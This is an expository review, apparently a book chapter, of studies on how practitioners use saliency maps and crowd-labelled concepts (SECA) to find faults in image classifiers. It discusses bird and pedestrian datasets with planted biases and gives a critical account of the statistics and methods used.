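In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) studied what practitioners want from explanations and how they use them. They belong to the group at Delft University of Technology that developed SECA, the crowd-labelling system mentioned earlier. They held 18 interviews to learn how practitioners look for faults and to design a tool with their help. Then they ran 18 one-hour sessions in which practitioners used the tool to debug a bird classifier.

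### What practitioners ask for

In the interviews, the researchers described a hypothetical network that classifies photographs of scenes. They showed participants photographs that the network had labelled correctly or incorrectly, based on relevant or irrelevant features, and asked them how they would decide whether the network was ready for deployment.

Participants often reasoned in concepts. For the bird classifier, a concept could be an entity ("cactus"), an attribute ("green"), a combination of the two ("green cactus") or an absence ("no cactus"). Some participants also varied the level of detail, moving to differently coloured parts of a wing if they saw no pattern in the whole wing. Saliency maps are poorly suited to this kind of reasoning, partly because they can't highlight something that is missing from the picture.

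Participants usually formed a hypothesis from one photograph and then checked it on others, one at a time. To speed this up, some wanted a summary across many photographs, such as that the network had looked at a cactus in 80% of the pictures it labelled "Gila woodpecker". To produce this count, the cactus must first be named in every picture, and some participants suggested using crowd workers or object detectors to do so.

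Most practitioners were more used to explanations in pictures, but a few insisted on text. They thought domain experts could judge a feature's relevance more easily from words, and they wanted to search for particular features or training images. The interviewers had already published a method that produces such text, so it would help to know whether other researchers hear the same requests.

*VibE*, an Apple study by Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025), interviewed seven engineers who develop computer vision models. One had looked at the burger photographs that a food detector handled badly and found other dishes, such as bread and fries, in the background of every one. The engineer couldn't tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither had caused the errors. Another spent one to two hours manually picking out faces with particular features because the data had no labels for those features.

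These engineers needed words mainly to sort photographs. This need differs slightly from the one Balayn and colleagues describe, because a list of the burger pictures that contain fries doesn't show whether the network responds to fries.

### A bird classifier with planted faults

For the debugging sessions, the researchers invented a company that wants to help bird lovers identify birds. An intern has trained a network on web photographs of ten species and then left the company. The participant takes over the network, decides whether the company can deploy it and, if not, proposes what to fix.

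The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the network would learn poor features. For example, every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker, a desert bird, contained a cactus, and no photograph of another species did. Some test photographs of Gila woodpeckers had no cactus.

Balayn and colleagues distinguish two ways such a fault can appear. An explicit failure is a wrong prediction, which lowers the accuracy figures. An implicit failure is a right prediction that rests on the wrong feature or on too few features, so accuracy figures don't reveal it. If the network recognises a woodpecker by the cactus it is sitting on, the failure is implicit, but the same fault can produce an explicit failure when the cactus is absent.

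The planted faults covered both kinds of failure, with features that were either irrelevant to the species or relevant but incomplete.

| Feature learned | Explicit failure | Implicit failure |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Cactus for the Gila woodpecker, missing from some test photographs | Water for the hooded merganser, present in training and test photographs |
| Incomplete | Red for the pine grosbeak, which fits the males but not the yellow females | Green for the monk parakeet, enough to tell it from the other nine species |

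Planting a fault this way is not certain to work, because the researchers controlled the photographs but not what the network learned from them.

One tab of the tool showed a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gave each label to each species. Clicking on a cell brought up its photographs, their SmoothGrad maps and the words that SECA's crowd workers had given for the highlighted regions. Other tabs listed the concepts that the network used overall and for each species, and let participants search for a concept or a combination of concepts.

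Each concept had scores for frequency, correctness and typicality. If the network used "cactus" in 20 of 100 photographs and was right in 5 of those 20, the concept got 20% for frequency and 25% for correctness. A separate "wiki" tab described the features an expert would use to recognise each species, so participants could compare learned features with expected ones.

### What the participants found

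Six of the 18 participants had developed a vision model once or never, five had less than four years of experience with such models, and seven had more. They first explored the tool freely while thinking aloud, then discussed four specific failures with the researchers. A participant got one point for identifying a fault and a suitable repair, and half a point for describing a fault well without finding a repair.

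The average score was 3.5, and the best participants reached 7. Balayn and colleagues count two thirds of the participants as successful. But nobody debugged the same network without the tool, so the score doesn't measure how much the explanations helped. The discussion of the four failures may also have raised the score. The researchers considered the proposed repairs more precise than those in their earlier interviews, which had used a different task and a hypothetical network.

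Five participants suggested adding classes to repair the network. For example, once they saw that it confused yellow female grosbeaks with American goldfinches, they could propose separate classes for male and female grosbeaks. Three others suspected a problem with the image processing, such as a resolution too low to show the differences between similar species.

People with more experience in computer vision generally found more faults. Some inexperienced participants found one or none because they didn't know where to start. They also tended to dismiss rare errors, whereas experienced participants pointed out that an error can be rare in a dataset and still do harm. The network had labelled a single lesser goldfinch as a hairy woodpecker, and only two people, both highly experienced, suggested a plausible cause.

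However, three of the seven most experienced participants found fewer than two faults. They did not want to look at features, and one of them cared only about "unknown unknowns", which are errors that a network makes with high confidence. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between these participants' idea of debugging and the tool, and leave the three out of their plots. That seems too quick, because the three are nearly half of the people best placed to judge the approach. They may have better ways of finding faults or just be used to other ones, and a one-hour session can't show which.

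The groups had five to seven people each, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so one or two different participants could change the pattern. The tool also relied on the researchers' own method for its overall lists of concepts. Other researchers might have built a different tool and seen different behaviour.

Most participants did not think of implicit failures unless the researchers prompted them. They started from the errors in the confusion matrix and often forgot that the network could classify a species accurately while relying on a poor feature. Some found implicit failures by accident while investigating an error, when they noticed that the maps of correctly classified photographs next to it also highlighted something irrelevant. Others deliberately checked the species that the network got right, or opened the overall list of concepts and were surprised to find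 "water" or "branch".

The list is the most interesting of these routes for an auditor, who can use it without having seen an error or suspecting a problem. Five participants used it together with their general knowledge. They quickly questioned "cactus" and "water", and noticed many colours where they would have expected shapes as well. However, the list can only help someone who thinks to check a network that appears to work.

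### Using words together with pictures

All but one participant preferred pictures to text, because they could skim several saliency maps quickly and reading took more effort. They still used the text because they knew little about birds. When a map highlighted part of a bird, they might not know whether that part mattered, and the text let them look it up in the expert's description.

Their lack of expertise also made the overall lists hard to read. Several said such lists would be easier to use in a field they knew. The experiment may therefore underestimate how useful words are to someone who works with birds or X-rays.

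One error shows why participants used the list of concepts and the photograph together. The network labelled an American goldfinch, a yellow bird, as a pine grosbeak. The list associated red with the grosbeak, but that didn't explain the mistake. The photograph did, because its brightness had made part of the picture look red. The crowd's labels didn't cover brightness, so nobody could have found this cause in the list alone.

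Only half of the participants used the search function. Three said it would be most efficient for people who already know which features to expect and which often cause trouble. One, who worked with medical images, wanted to search for background features, such as part of a pacemaker in an X-ray.

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, studied how to connect words with pictures. Their 24 participants, with varying experience of machine learning and birdwatching, tried mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. One explanation was a bar chart of named concepts, with the concepts missing from the photograph crossed out. Sixteen participants found the static version of this chart confusing. In an interactive version, pointing at a word marked its place in the photograph. For heat maps and image patches, pointing at a region showed the name of the bird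 part.

Participants found it significantly easier to connect pixels with meanings in these versions and preferred them to the static ones, but their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions. The explanations were mock-ups, so the preference is evidence about presentation and can't show whether anyone understood a real network better.

### Misreadings and confirmation bias

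Participants in the debugging sessions often made the mistake of assuming that features were relevant if the prediction was right and irrelevant if it was wrong. In the woodpecker example, someone reasoning this way would accept the cactus as relevant whenever the network got the species right, and so miss an implicit failure. These participants reconsidered after a warning.

Some participants formed a wrong hypothesis from very few photographs, didn't check it, and proposed a repair based on it. Another decided that the network was biased towards colour for most species, then looked at photographs of several species and took them as confirmation, without asking which colours or species were affected or looking for other faults. Balayn and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Colour was behind some of the planted faults, but the participant's hypothesis was too general to guide a repair.

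The word lists introduced some errors. A concept could look interesting even though it appeared in very few photographs. Participants also preferred lists that compared only two species, because these matched the error they were investigating, but a feature that separates two species may matter little when the network has to choose among ten. One participant realised this, but worried so much about causing new errors elsewhere that they benefited little from the tool.

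Few people questioned the explanations. Only two asked how the researchers had computed the saliency maps, and nobody considered that the highlighted pixels might contain noise. Four questioned whether the words for a highlighted region describe what the network responds to, since it might respond only to the green of the cactus, for example. Naming a region makes an explanation easier to discuss, but the name can seem more certain than the highlighting it is based on.

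Several participants wanted the tool to compare learned features with the expert's description automatically and show only the suspicious ones. Balayn and colleagues advise against relying on this because it is sometimes unclear whether a feature is relevant, as in their example of the cactus. Gila woodpeckers nest in cacti, so a birdwatcher might reasonably treat a cactus as a clue, but a network that depends on cacti will still have trouble recognizing a Gila woodpecker at a garden feeder.

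### Whether features matter before deployment

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, asked how practitioners decide that a model is ready for use. They interviewed 18 people with at least three years of experience in industry or public organisations. The scenario involved a network that classifies rooms for blind people. It was trained on photographs from the web, but its users would take pictures in their own homes. The number of interviews and the type of task are the same as in the interviews for the bird tool, so the two papers may share participants and may not be independent evidence.

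Seventeen of the 18 participants discussed problems with the features that a network learns. This probably overstates how often they think about features in their jobs, because the example photographs hinted at such problems and the interviewers showed examples of explanations before the interviews ended. Three quarters of the participants with moderate or high experience needed prompting before they discussed looking for faults when no errors were visible. The scenario gave them a good reason to look for such faults, though, because bright, professional web photographs differ from pictures taken in ordinary homes.

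Some participants saw little point in inspecting features. One said that at 99.9% accuracy they would no longer look at saliency maps. Another asked why people are so keen to interpret networks when we can't interpret our own brains. A few never treated an irrelevant feature as a fault. If the network still made few errors on new photographs representative of its intended use, they would accept whatever features it had learned.

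This position is reasonable if such photographs are available. A test set with enough woodpeckers away from cacti would expose the cactus fault without any explanation. Balayn and colleagues reply, like Tocchetti and colleagues, that a representative set can be impossible to collect.

Even participants who cared about features rarely tested their suspicions. Only three described a way of testing a hypothesis other than changing the model or data and seeing whether the results improved. One of them would cover everything in a picture except the suspected feature and check whether the network became more confident. Yuan and colleagues found the same habit among the engineers at Apple, who seldom validated a hypothesis before changing the model, the data or the way they measured performance.

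The participants in *Faulty or Ready?* mentioned using almost no explanations other than saliency maps. Some experts cared more about a map's overall shape than about what it highlighted. For instance, they took very small bright areas as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network has fitted its training photographs too closely to work well on new ones. Most participants also used maps to communicate with clients or others about how well a model worked. Words would add little to judging a map's shape, though they might help with this communication.

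Some participants asked for text, so that they could search for features they expected or feared, and for statistics on which objects appear in misclassified pictures. But when the interviewers showed SECA's lists to experienced participants who didn't know them, only half could think of a use for them. Inexperienced participants couldn't think of a use for saliency maps or for the lists. Lack of training may partly explain this. In the bird sessions, people who were stuck found faults once the researchers described how others had used the explanations.

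### Disagreement about expert knowledge

Practitioners also disagreed about whether they need an expert's list of expected features. In the interviews for the bird tool, some argued that practitioners must understand the subject before looking at the model. Others did not explicitly consult domain knowledge but still used their own understanding to judge which features looked wrong.

In the debugging sessions, participants could open the expert's description with one click. All but one used domain knowledge, though not consistently. Two participants correctly worked out that the Gila and hairy woodpeckers differ in body colour, but never opened the page on the pine grosbeak and so missed the difference between its males and females.

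One experienced participant in *Faulty or Ready?* doubted that anyone can say what a network should look at. For example, people expect a dining table in a dining room, but a kitchen can have a table too. Others left such questions to domain experts, including whether a mistake was acceptable. Access to these experts was one of their main problems, so the wiki tab made comparing the network's features with the expected ones much easier than it usually is.

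A later survey suggests that people already compare explanations with expert knowledge, although often for another purpose. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. The most common methods, used by 24 of them, score how much each part of the input contributed to the model's output, as saliency maps do. Fifteen said they had evaluated their explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, and 8 said they had either not checked whether the explanations were faithful to the model or assumed that they were. Fifteen respondents said they had difficulty knowing how to check the quality of an explanation.

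If an explanation gives "cactus" as the reason for a prediction and an ornithologist objects, either the explanation is wrong or the network has learned a bad feature. Keeping only the explanations that experts agree with would discard the ones that reveal bad features. An expert's objection can reveal a problem in the network only if we have separate evidence that the explanation is accurate.

Twenty-six of the 34 respondents said explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed natural language processing practitioners and found low satisfaction with current explanation methods.

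### Debugging with words from a model

Yuan and colleagues also built a tool that supplies words, but the words come from other AI models instead of a crowd. The tool groups similar photographs, and a language model summarises each group from machine-written captions. The tool then gives the language model captions of the ten worst and ten best results in a group and prompts it for concepts that distinguish them. Engineers can search all the data for a phrase and compare errors on the matching images with errors on the rest.

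Six engineers tried it, two on each of three kinds of model. One studied a model that takes a single picture of an object and generates views from other angles. The model did badly on a group of containers, and one of the suggested concepts was "objects with holes or cutouts". The engineer narrowed this to plant containers with holes and found 22 of them, 7 of which belonged to the group. Without these 7, the group's average error was no longer significantly higher than the whole dataset's, and the engineer concluded that such containers accounted for the high errors. This is suggestive, but the 7 included the containers with the highest errors in the group, and removing the worst cases lowers an average whatever they have in common.

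The engineer with more experience with that model relied less on the statistics. This engineer noticed a toy car pictured from below, recognised that a bunny should have been on top of it, and explained that the model works better from certain angles. Because the fault lay in the camera angle, a search based only on object type could have missed it.

This tool describes in words the images on which a model does badly. It doesn't examine the features the model uses, so it can work with models whose internals are inaccessible, but it is poorly suited to finding implicit failures. If every test photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus and the network labelled them all correctly, the tool would have no errors to start from.

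## Crowd-labelled image regions, tested on models with planted biases

The word lists in the bird-debugging tool came from SECA ("SEmantic Concept extraction and Analysis"), and a few participants doubted that the words described what the network responds to. Balayn and colleagues had tested this when they introduced SECA in 2021. They gave networks chosen faults and checked whether they could be identified from SECA's output. *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)* (Soilis, 2020), a master's thesis by one of the team, describes an earlier version of the system and includes results that the later paper leaves out.

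### From saliency maps to a table of words

The auditor gives SECA a trained network and a random sample of images, for example 300 photographs that the network has labelled as ambulances or moving vans. SECA first computes a SmoothGrad map for each photograph. People then describe only the regions that the map highlights, which reduces their work and excludes parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the prediction.

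Each worker then sees the photograph next to a copy overlaid with the heat map, draws a box around each highlighted thing, and types one word for the thing and others for its properties. A blue cross on the side of an ambulance is labelled "cross" with the attribute "blue". Workers choose their own words because a menu would limit them to concepts the researchers had thought of. Soilis also hid the network's prediction from them so that they wouldn't look for evidence to support it.

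When people type their own labels, they use different words for the same thing. SECA corrects the spelling and then merges words with similar meanings. It represents each word as a word embedding, a list of numbers learned from large collections of text, so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. A clustering algorithm groups words with similar numbers, and the most central word in each group replaces the others. This correctly merged "tooth" with "teeth" and "belly" with "stomach". But the algorithm doesn't use the picture, so it grouped a lobster's "antenna" with words for network equipment. It also merged "hand", "fingers" and "thumb", which loses detail.

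The result is a table with one row per photograph and one column per concept. A cell contains 1 if someone named the concept in a highlighted region of that photograph, and 0 otherwise. An orange cross gets a 1 in three columns, "cross", "orange" and "orange cross", so the auditor can ask whether the network relies on crosses or just on the colour. A concept marked 0 may still be in the photograph, either in a dark part of the map or in a bright part where nobody named it.

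### Measuring how strongly a concept goes with a label

Suppose, using invented counts, that the network labelled 150 photographs as ambulances and 150 as vans, and workers named a flashing light in 100 of the ambulances and 20 of the vans.

| | Predicted ambulance | Predicted van | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing light named | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Flashing light not named | 50 | 130 | 180 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

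If the light had nothing to do with the label, we would expect the 120 photographs with a light to split evenly, 60 and 60, and the other 180 to split 90 and 90. The chi-square statistic measures how far the observed counts $O$ are from these expected counts $E$:

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}=\frac{40^2}{60}+\frac{40^2}{60}+\frac{40^2}{90}+\frac{40^2}{90}\approx 89$$

For a table of this size, chance alone gives a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, and SECA keeps the concepts that pass this test. Chi-square also grows with the number of photographs, so it's a poor measure of how strong an association is. SECA therefore converts it to Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1:

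$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,\min(r-1,\,c-1)}}=\sqrt{\frac{89}{300\times 1}}\approx 0.54$$

$N$ is the number of photographs, $r$ is the number of labels, and $c$ is the number of values the concept can take, which is always two. $V$ is SECA's main typicality score.

V doesn't show which label a concept goes with. It would still be 0.54 if workers had named the light in 20 ambulances and 100 vans, so the auditor has to check the counts. Balayn and colleagues seem to have confused the labels in one test. They stamped the time of day on photographs of men, but they discuss "hour" and "minute" as concepts for women.

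V also measures only how much a concept's frequency differs between labels. In Soilis's vehicle data, the annotator named something black in 83% of the ambulances and 75% of the vans. V for "black" was 0.09, and it would be low even if the network depended heavily on black parts to recognise both vehicles. SECA also reports how often each concept occurs with each label, and such a concept would show up in those frequencies.

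The significance test is easy to pass. By the formula above, a concept named in four photographs of ambulances and none of vans is significant. The program also runs many tests. For a task with photographs of pedestrians, Soilis counted 1,265 concepts and combinations, or 3,932 including negations. If none of these were really associated with the label, about 200 of the 3,932 would still pass at the 5% level. Soilis and later Balayn and colleagues disregard values of V below 0.2, which excludes many more chance findings than the significance test does. With 300 photographs and two labels, a V of 0.2 corresponds to a chi-square of 12, which occurs by chance about once in 1,900 tests.

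### Combining concepts with AND and NOT

Combinations of concepts, such as "cross sign without sky", are hard to test with TCAV, but SECA only needs a new column in the table. An AND column contains 1 for each photograph where both concepts were named, an OR column contains 1 where at least one was named, and a NOT column swaps a concept's ones and zeros. AND applies to the whole photograph, so a photograph of a white cross and a red door would match "red AND cross", whereas "red cross" requires both words in the label of one box.

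In the vehicle task, the side of a vehicle combined with a coloured stripe was associated with ambulances, and the side combined with the chassis was associated with vans. Stripes alone were typical of ambulances, but Balayn and colleagues found that stripes without a flashing light were associated with vans, with a V of 0.44, which a list of single concepts would not have revealed.

NOT is useful only in combinations. On its own, "NOT light" has the same V as "light", because it swaps the two rows of the table above, which leaves chi-square unchanged.

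For combinations of three or more concepts, SECA uses association rules, a technique that supermarkets use to find products that people buy together. It scores each rule by its lift. In the example, 83% of the photographs with a flashing light are ambulances, compared with 50% of all photographs, so the lift is 0.83/0.50, or about 1.67. Soilis found that any concept that occurs with only one label gets the highest possible lift, however rare it is. In a task with three kinds of sea and freshwater animals, the top 20 rules all tied at 3.19, although one covered 10% of the photographs and another 25%. In another test, a single labelling mistake moved an important concept from a tie for first place to eleventh. Dropping rare rules helps, but someone has to choose the cutoff.

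SECA can also fit a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the concepts that ends in a label. For the pedestrians, one branch covered only 25 of the 300 photographs, those where annotators had named none of "long", "ear", "background", "black" and "road", and predicted "male" with 96% accuracy. With 78 concepts and so few photographs, a tree picks up many accidental patterns, and Balayn and colleagues advise using only its first levels when there is little data.

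### The logic of a planted bias

Planting a bias gives the researchers a known answer to compare with SECA's list of concepts. If every photograph of a woman has a white date on it and every photograph of a man has a yellow one, the network can easily tell them apart by the date's colour, and a correct explanation should mention the colours. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* notes that measures of explanation quality often rely on data of this kind.

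The test works only if the network has learned the planted feature. Balayn and colleagues inferred this from accuracy. Soilis reports that the network for pedestrians reached 76% accuracy on ordinary photographs, while four versions trained and tested on stamped photographs all reached about 99%. The stamps were the only thing added, so they almost certainly explain the improvement.

A stricter check is to test the network on images without the planted feature, as Kim and colleagues did with their captions. For SECA, this would mean removing the stamps or replacing them with the wrong ones, then seeing whether accuracy falls sharply.

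### Dates, times and cities

The pedestrian photographs came from surveillance cameras in Hong Kong and were labelled "male" or "female", a binary that Balayn and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation. They made four biased versions of the data and trained an Inception V3 network on each.

| Stamp on women's photographs | Stamp on men's photographs | Leading concepts found by SECA (V) |
|---|---|---|
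| Date | Date and time | hour, minute (0.93) |
| White date | Yellow date | yellow year (0.96), yellow (0.94), white (0.83) |
| Date alone, or date and time with a city | Date and time alone, or date with a city | neither city nor minute (0.50), city without hour (0.46) |
| White date, or yellow date and time | Yellow date, or white date and time | yellow hour (0.60), white minute (0.53) |

SECA identified the planted bias every time. The version with cities is the hardest, because half of the photographs of each sex have a city and half have a time, so neither is informative alone and the network has to combine them. This version resembles the odd-or-even counterexample that Yeh and colleagues used against TCAV. The scores of 0.46 and 0.50 are better than they may look, because a combination that occurs in half of one class and never in the other can't score above 0.58 when the classes are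 the same size.

As Balayn and colleagues describe it, though, SECA automatically combines only concepts that are significant on their own. In the test with cities, neither "city" nor "hour" should be significant alone. Soilis's earlier program could pair them anyway, which is presumably how the pairs turned up. An auditor who relied on the automatic combinations could miss this sort of bias.

The test with dates and times shows that planting a feature doesn't fully determine the right answer, because the researchers didn't know which part of it the network would use. Soilis expected the women's date stamps to appear in the output, but "day" reached only 0.24. On the women's photographs, the maps often highlighted the place where the time would have been instead of the date. This makes sense because every photograph had a date, so the network only needed to check for a time.

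It's less clear how many false alarms SECA raises. Balayn and colleagues report a few possibly irrelevant concepts, "always" with a V below 0.2. Their example is "coat", which scored 0.19 because coats appeared next to the stamps. But the full results in Soilis's appendix include "shirt" at 0.62 and "long hair" at 0.30 in the test with coloured dates, and "short" at 0.28 in the test with times. The maps may have extended past the stamps onto nearby clothing. Or the network may have used clothes and hair as well, since a planted bias doesn't stop it from using other features. Either way, an auditor would take "shirt" at 0.62 seriously.

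### Pedestrians from behind and fish out of water

In the other tests, the researchers added nothing to the photographs. For the orientation bias, they kept only women photographed from behind and men photographed from the front. Soilis reports that the leading concepts were "hair" for women, at 0.71, and "neck" and "cheek" for men, at 0.61 and 0.48. With the original photographs, "hair" alone was not significant, and the network's predictions were associated with long and short hair instead.

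That fits the planted bias, but a much less informative map would give the same result. A person seen from behind has no visible cheeks. If a map highlighted the head in every photograph, annotators would write "hair" for the women and "cheek" for the men, whatever the network was using.

The same problem affects the stamps. A map that highlighted a random half of each photograph would cover the yellow date on about half of the men's photographs and on none of the women's, which have no yellow date. This would give a V of about 0.58 without any information from the network. The scores above 0.9 are well beyond this, but many of the others are not. Balayn and colleagues could have measured the effect by running SECA on random maps or on maps from an untrained network, but they report no such control.

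In the "fish" task, the researchers compared an Inception V3 network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a copy they had trained further on only three: the great white shark, the tench (a freshwater fish) and the American lobster. In the photographs, sharks almost always appear in the sea, tench in an angler's hands, and lobsters on a plate. The researchers expected the copy to rely more on these backgrounds.

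For the copy, SECA found water at 0.70, faces at 0.65, grass at 0.58, trees at 0.47 and plates at 0.35. Balayn and colleagues write that these concepts did not come up for the original network, but their table lists water at about 0.6 and white plates at 0.31 for it. Only faces, grass and trees are unique to the copy. Because the photographs are of the same three classes, this difference probably comes from the networks rather than the photographs.

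The copy may not have depended on the backgrounds. It reached 98% accuracy, compared with 88% for the original, but it chose among three classes instead of 1,000, which is easier with any features. Its two leading concepts were still the tench's body and the lobster's claw.

The researchers also compared Inception V3 with VGG16, an older design that earlier work had found to rely on different pixels. In the fish task, the two models shared seven of their top ten concepts, though in a different order. Balayn and colleagues write that Inception V3 used shark fins and tench heads and VGG16 did not. In Soilis's fuller list, these concepts ranked ninth and tenth for Inception V3 and nineteenth and seventeenth for VGG16, so the difference was one of degree. SECA gives different results for different networks, but this comparison had no planted feature to check them against.

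### Comparison with ACE

Balayn and colleagues ran ACE on the same networks, and its clusters of image patches mostly suggested colours. For ambulances in the original Inception V3 network, the five leading clusters were black bumpers, black or grey tyres, black things in general, orange or red things, and grey windows or bumpers. SECA's leading concept for ambulances was "stripe". For a copy trained further on the two vehicle classes, SECA found flashing lights at 0.61 and crosses at 0.39. "Sky" was not listed, which is the kind of result the auditor wanted.

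"Stripe" is more useful than "orange or red" to someone who wants to change the training data. Bianchi and colleagues recently made a related criticism, that automatic methods can produce many noisy concepts when they cut up images without regard to the network's activations.

However, the comparison favours SECA in several ways. ACE returns patches without words, so the researchers had to name them, and they dropped clusters in which they could not recognise a concept. They also knew which method each output came from. The pedestrian photographs were only 75 by 75 pixels. At its finest setting, ACE divides a photograph into about 80 pieces of some 70 pixels each, so it's not surprising that colour was often the only recognisable property.

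The two methods also make different comparisons, as Soilis points out. For the original network, ACE compares ambulances with 999 other classes, whereas SECA compares them only with vans. Black tyres could therefore help distinguish ambulances in ACE's comparison but not in SECA's. ACE did find some backgrounds. In the original network, it gave white dishes a TCAV score of 0.86 for lobsters, while SECA ranked white plates far down its list.

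### How many photographs are enough

To find out how much labelling SECA needs, Balayn and colleagues labelled 800 photographs per task. They used 400 as a reference, drew smaller samples from the rest and checked how well each sample reproduced the reference list, repeating this ten times. With 300 photographs, SECA recovered nearly all concepts with a V above 0.2, and the scores differed from the reference by about 0.03 on average. With 200, it recovered at least 90% of these concepts. For concepts with a V above 0.4, 100 photographs were enough.

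These figures show that the output is stable, but not that it is correct, because the reference also came from SECA. If the maps regularly miss a feature, they will miss it in both samples.

The level of detail in the words also matters. When the researchers named parts of the shark separately, each part had a V of about 0.65 or less, below the background's 0.74. When they merged the parts into "shark", it scored 0.83. An auditor who read only the detailed list might conclude that the network relies mainly on the background. Balayn and colleagues recommend combining detailed concepts with OR to check for this.

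Labelling 300 photographs took Soilis or a colleague three to five hours. Soilis estimates that answering one TCAV question about one class takes about two hours of computing on ordinary hardware, plus the time to collect example pictures. Crowd workers were slower in the later study. Three of them labelled each set of ten photographs, averaging 28 minutes each, which comes to about 42 hours of work for 300 photographs.

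### Who did the labelling

The authors labelled the maps themselves in all the tests described so far. In Soilis's experiments, either Soilis or the supervising doctoral student labelled each dataset alone, after the two had agreed on what to name and which words to use. Balayn and colleagues say they used trained annotators because the ambiguities of crowd work would have made it hard to judge the rest of the method.

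That is a sensible first step, but the labellers had also planted the biases. Someone who has put yellow dates on photographs will recognise a fragment of one in a faint highlight, and will write "hour" and "year", the words needed to tell a date from a time. An outsider might write "text" or "numbers" for both, and the table would then no longer show the bias in the first stamp test. Adebayo and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work on explanations, in which people knew the spurious signal ahead of time. These tests show that SECA's statistics can recover a bias from labels written by people who already know about it.

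Mechanical Turk workers labelled photographs for the fish task, which used the network trained further on three classes. The workers were from the United Kingdom and the United States, and each had at least 5,000 approved tasks. The researchers compared the concepts from the crowd's labels with those from their own. They measured precision, the share of the crowd's concepts that matched one of the researchers', and recall, the share of the researchers' concepts that the crowd's matched. They repeated the comparison after merging their own labels into broader ones.

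| Detail of the authors' labels | Precision | Recall | Average error in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Coarse | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At the finest level, fewer than half of the crowd's concepts matched the expected ones. Balayn and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the matches were measured. A program compared the two lists using word embeddings, and it missed matches when people chose different words for the same thing. For example, the expected list had "shellfish" and "sauce", while workers had written "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid". Only a few small background objects, such as lemons and corn, were actually missing. The crowd also found the main backgrounds: water for sharks, grass, trees and human body parts for tench, and plates for lobsters.

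The examples are convincing but limited, and the true agreement is plausibly higher than the table suggests. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, also found significant agreement when five people sorted highlighted regions into concepts. But the rise in recall to 1.00 only weakly supports the reply, because the researchers' coarse labels are little more than "lobster", "shark", "tench", "background" and some colours, which are hard to miss. Precision barely improved, but that isn't strong evidence against the reply, since the researchers merged only their own labels and left the workers' detailed ones unchanged. The simplest way to settle the question would be to match the two lists by hand.

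More importantly, mismatched vocabulary affects SECA itself as well as its evaluation. Suppose that half of the highlighted flashing lights in the earlier example are labelled "light" and the other half "beacon", and the clustering doesn't merge them. Each word then occurs in 50 ambulances and 10 vans, and V drops from 0.54 to 0.33. Something similar happened with the tench, where some workers wrote "human head" and others "man head" or "boy head". The words ended up in two clusters, and one of the clusters looked irrelevant. An average error of 0.18 is large compared with the cut-off of 0.2 for taking a concept seriously.

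The results support the claim that a crowd can find the main backgrounds in one task with three classes. This is more modest than Balayn and colleagues' conclusion that crowd labels give explanations of "similar correctness" to their own. Workers also contributed words that the researchers hadn't used, such as "dorsal fin" and "caudal fin". Some named the species of fish, but a label such as "tench" only repeats what the auditor already knows about the picture.

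### What V can say about the network

SECA's scores show that people named a concept in highlighted regions more often with one label than with another. This can happen even if the network doesn't rely on the concept. Coats, for example, got a score because they were next to a stamp. Similarly, if ambulances usually have their flashing lights above an orange stripe, a map that highlights the stripe imprecisely will also give the lights a high V. SECA never changes a photograph to see what happens to the prediction, but an auditor could test whether the lights matter by painting over them and checking whether the network still predicts "ambulance". Ghorbani and colleagues did something similar for ACE when they removed its top concepts from photographs.

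The table also doesn't record how bright a region is. Soilis tried a version that included the average brightness inside each box. For the pedestrians, it gave almost the same list. For the vehicles, "window AND vehicle side" had a V of 0.29 without brightness, because it occurred in 61% of ambulances and 31% of vans. But it was brighter in the vans, and when brightness was included, the difference was not significant.

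Errors in the saliency maps carry over into every later step. Annotators can't name a feature that the map fails to highlight, and they will name a region that it highlights by mistake. SECA can use other kinds of saliency map, but it can't detect when a map is wrong. In the X-ray experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, maps partly highlighted a hospital tag even for a network that ignored it. An annotator would have labelled that region "tag", just as they would for a network that relied on the tag.

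The name may be wrong even if the map is perfect. When part of a woman's hair was highlighted, Soilis's annotators often wrote "long hair", because they could see from the whole photograph that it was long. Soilis acknowledges that the network may not be sensitive to length at all. It could be responding to a dark area beside the face. This affects one of the paper's more striking findings, that the network for pedestrians relies on a stereotype of long and short hair.

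Finally, all the tasks had two or three classes. Balayn and colleagues expect that tasks with many more classes would need more labelled photographs. Even if 100 photographs per class were still enough, a network with 1,000 classes would need 100,000, which would take about 14,000 hours to label at the crowd's pace. An auditor could compare a few classes at a time, but the result would depend on which classes were compared. For example, a flashing light separates ambulances from vans, but fire engines have one too, so the light's V might be close to zero for the same network if the auditor compared ambulances with fire engines.

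## Other tasks in which people name what a network has learned

In SECA, Balayn and colleagues have workers box and name whatever a saliency map highlights. Other researchers have people label pictures before there is any network to explain, describe single units, name groups of patches, or just answer yes or no. How the work is divided between people and programs affects how much human work an explanation takes and which features can appear in it.

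### Matching units to existing labels

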